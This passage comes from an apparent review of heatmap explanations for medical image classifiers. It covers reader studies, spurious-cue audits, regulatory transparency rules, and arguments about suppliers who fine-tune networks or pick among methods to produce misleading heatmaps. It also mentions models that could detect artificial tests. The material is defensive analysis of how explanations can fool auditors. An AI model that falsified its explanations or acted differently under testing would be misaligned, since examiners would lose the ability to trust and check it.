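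A misplaced heatmap might also cause the opposite error. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) includes a case in which the system correctly called a lesion malignant. Seven of eight readers thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong region. Seven kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one senior reader switched to malignant. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate what went wrong, and the readers might have kept their diagnosis without any heatmap. Advocates of heatmaps hope that readers will discount a prediction when its heatmap looks wrong, but doing so here would have meant missing a cancer.

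Some clinicians distrust heatmaps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged the explanations of a model for diagnosing a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were broad, generic and in the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. A supplier could respond by retraining the model to match expert masks, which would improve the heatmaps but might not improve anything else.

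### Searching for a cue that nobody has named

Unlike a clinician, who judges one prediction at a time, an engineer or auditor has to decide whether a whole model is fit for use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help with that decision when the model relies on a cue the auditor doesn't know about.

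The researchers built defective networks on purpose. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children in one age group, and the network learned to use the tag. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes. The network's score was the fraction of these images that switched to the class linked to the cue. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as defective, and those below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as sound.

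They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM). The next table gives the results on hand X-rays for vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Defective network's heatmap and a map of the cue alone, on images with the cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Heatmaps of a defective and a sound network, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.55 | 0.47–0.49 |
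| Heatmaps of a defective and a sound network, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.24–0.29 |

If an image contained the tag, the defective network's heatmap showed it fairly well. The blur was nearly invisible in the heatmaps even when the network depended on it. The sound network's heatmaps tended to highlight the tag as well, which created a risk of false alarms. Part of the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps may come from the dark areas that most of them share.

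The last row simulates an auditor whose images happen not to contain the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the defect in this case. This is less clear under their own rule of thumb, which treats values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps did look different. The auditor would still struggle to use this difference, because there is normally no sound network to compare with and a new random seed alone can change the heatmaps. Comparing pairs of sound networks would have shown how much of the difference came from the defect.

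Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A randomly chosen group received a warning that the model might rely on spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. These were the median ratings.

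| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call the other explanations ineffective, which is fair if an effective explanation has to lead to rejection. But even without a warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, and left the rating of the sound model unchanged. People with heatmaps hesitated, which might lead a careful organisation to run further tests.

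*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Neither side tested networks whose owners wanted to hide the cue.

### What official texts ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators wrote a set of transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Tazbaz (2024) announced them on 13 June 2024 in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result. It calls sharing this logic valuable when it is available and easy to understand, because it helps users assess the output critically. The experiment by Jabbour and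 colleagues gives reason to doubt how much sharing the logic helps.

The principles are considerations for good practice rather than rules. They also recommend telling users about known biases and failure modes, patient groups missing from the data, how to test the device at a new site, and ways to address vulnerabilities. They do not cover checking whether an explanation is faithful or whether somebody could falsify it, so a supplier could follow all of them and still unknowingly deliver false heatmaps.

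The EU's AI Act is binding law. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the attacks it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

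None of these three articles requires explanations to be tested against manipulation. Article 15 protects the output from interference by unauthorised third parties, and a heatmap on the screen is arguably part of that output. This protection applies more clearly to an outsider who alters an image than to a supplier who retrains the network.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) addresses the problem most directly in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper for experts who work on putting the AI Act into practice. It covers explanations computed for an already finished model, including all the attribution methods in the X-ray experiments. BSI considers these explanations useful for research and for improving models in industry, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in official assessments. The paper warns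 assessors but does not require any tests. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, raises similar concerns about security.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability as one of several foundations for trustworthy machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper on the subject also develops an ethics-based assessment and "learning assurance", which concerns the soundness of the training process. An explanation is therefore one part of the evidence, a smaller role than it has in the following argument.

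### "The classifier is safe because its heatmaps fall on the lesion"

A supplier could build this argument from figures like those in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. On 912 CT images, the model's Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average IoU of 0.72 with the lesions that radiologists had outlined, and a hit rate of 0.91. These scores are high compared with those in the chest X-ray studies. To conclude from them that the model is safe, the supplier needs at least four further premises.

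| Premise | How it could fail | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap is faithful | The network relies on something outside the lesion | Prediction changes when the lesion is covered or replaced, and not when other regions are |
| The weights are honest | The supplier trained the heatmaps to match the masks | Training records, access to the weights, and tests chosen after delivery |
| The image is untouched | Someone changed the pixels on the way to the network | A secure link from scanner to classifier |
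| The reader would notice an error | The reader accepts a wrong prediction with a plausible heatmap | A reader study with planted errors and falsified heatmaps |

Replacing the lesion with healthy tissue in the image can test the first premise, which overlap alone can't establish. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9. If this falls to 0.2 after the replacement, and hardly changes when other parts of the image are altered, the heatmap is probably right about that patient. If it stays at 0.88, the network can make the prediction without the lesion, however high the IoU. The supplier would need to repeat this test for many patients, with realistic replacements.

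A high overlap score isn't evidence that the supplier trained the network honestly either, because the chest X-ray experiments showed that a dishonest supplier can raise the score by fine-tuning. Records of how the supplier trained the network, including whether it used the masks, would be more informative than additional heatmaps.

A digital signature would help detect changes to the image. The scanner computes a code from the pixels with a secret key, and the code no longer matches if anyone later changes a pixel. Compressing the image would also break the signature, so the hospital would have to sign the image again after each legitimate change. A signature doesn't protect against a trigger that was already in front of the scanner, such as a sticker.

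The last premise looks weakest, because readers did poorly even with faithful heatmaps. The lung study does report that heatmaps raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, or from about 30 errors to one on 912 images, and that they read about 25 per cent faster. But they always read the scans first without heatmaps and then with them, so seeing the same scan again could explain some or all of the gain. The study also doesn't show what they would have done with a misleading heatmap.

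A better study would compare true, falsified and absent heatmaps for both right and wrong predictions, and count how often readers reject the prediction in each case. It would have to be large. Judging by the confidence interval in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, a trial of that size would reliably detect an effect of about 7 percentage points. Detecting an effect half as large would require roughly four times as many clinicians, or about 1,800.

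Replacing the reader with an automatic check doesn't look promising so far. According to Chapagai and colleagues, 56.6 per cent of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported in Hanoi were false alarms. Keeping only the half the network was most confident about lowered this share to 42.1 per cent. Keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest lowered it only to 50.3 per cent, and slightly raised it on images from the training hospital.

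Even if all four premises hold, the classifier may be unsafe, because the argument covers only the lesions it reports. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet-121 from NIH images to Stanford images, the share of oedema cases it detected fell from 42.4 to 0.8 per cent. It still usually ranked patients with oedema above those without it, with an AUROC over 0.82, but the threshold for reporting oedema no longer suited the images. A reader who checks heatmaps only for reported findings would not see the missed cases. Testing the classifier on labelled images from the new hospital would reveal the failure without heatmaps.

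### When provider and examiner have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are unsuitable whenever their provider wants to avoid scrutiny. Such a provider aims to deploy an accurate classifier with explanations that nobody can contest.

Bordt and colleagues point out that an algorithm represents the world coarsely and incompletely, which limits what an explanation can express. The age model's heatmap, for example, could point to the bones, but the clinician had to work out that bones meant age. Bordt and colleagues also argue that even within this limited representation no single explanation is the true one, which leaves the provider free to choose. The disagreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik fits this argument.

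The provider has this freedom even without optimising against a particular explanation method. The developer in the income-prediction audit of Heo and colleagues had to retrain the network to hide race and sex, but a provider with unmanipulated weights can compute heatmaps with ten methods and show the hospital the most convincing set. If each method independently had a 20 per cent chance of passing the hospital's overlap test by luck, at least one would pass 89 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). The true figure would be lower because real methods resemble each other, but a test of heatmaps against manipulation would not detect this selection.

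The argument is strong against accepting a supplier's explanation as proof, but weaker if the supplier must state what the explanation implies about the network's behaviour. For example, either side can check the claim "The prediction will not change if you cover the scanner label", whichever attribution method suggested it. The examiner then needs access to the network and some protection against a model that can detect artificial tests. Most of the evidence then comes from the test, and the heatmap only suggests what to test.

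Heatmaps are better evidence when the parties cooperate, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80 per cent of classifiers are sound, and that 90 per cent of sound classifiers and 30 per cent of unsound ones have heatmaps that fall mostly on the lesion. Such heatmaps then multiply the odds of soundness by 0.9/0.3 = 3, from 4:1 to 12:1, which raises the probability from 80 to 92 per cent. If suppliers retrain unsound classifiers until 90 per cent of them also have such heatmaps, the factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

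A developer looking for faults also loses only an afternoon of testing to a false lead. In one case, a heatmap gave the first sign that a network was classifying leaves by the agar underneath them. To check for a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and computing the heatmap for the class that the cue favours.

This requires someone to suspect the cue. Developers of an X-ray classifier can work with radiologists and scanner operators to list possible cues, such as labels, tubes, patient posture and signs of age, and test each one by editing images. Blurring also needs a direct test, because the heatmaps barely showed it even when the network depended on it.
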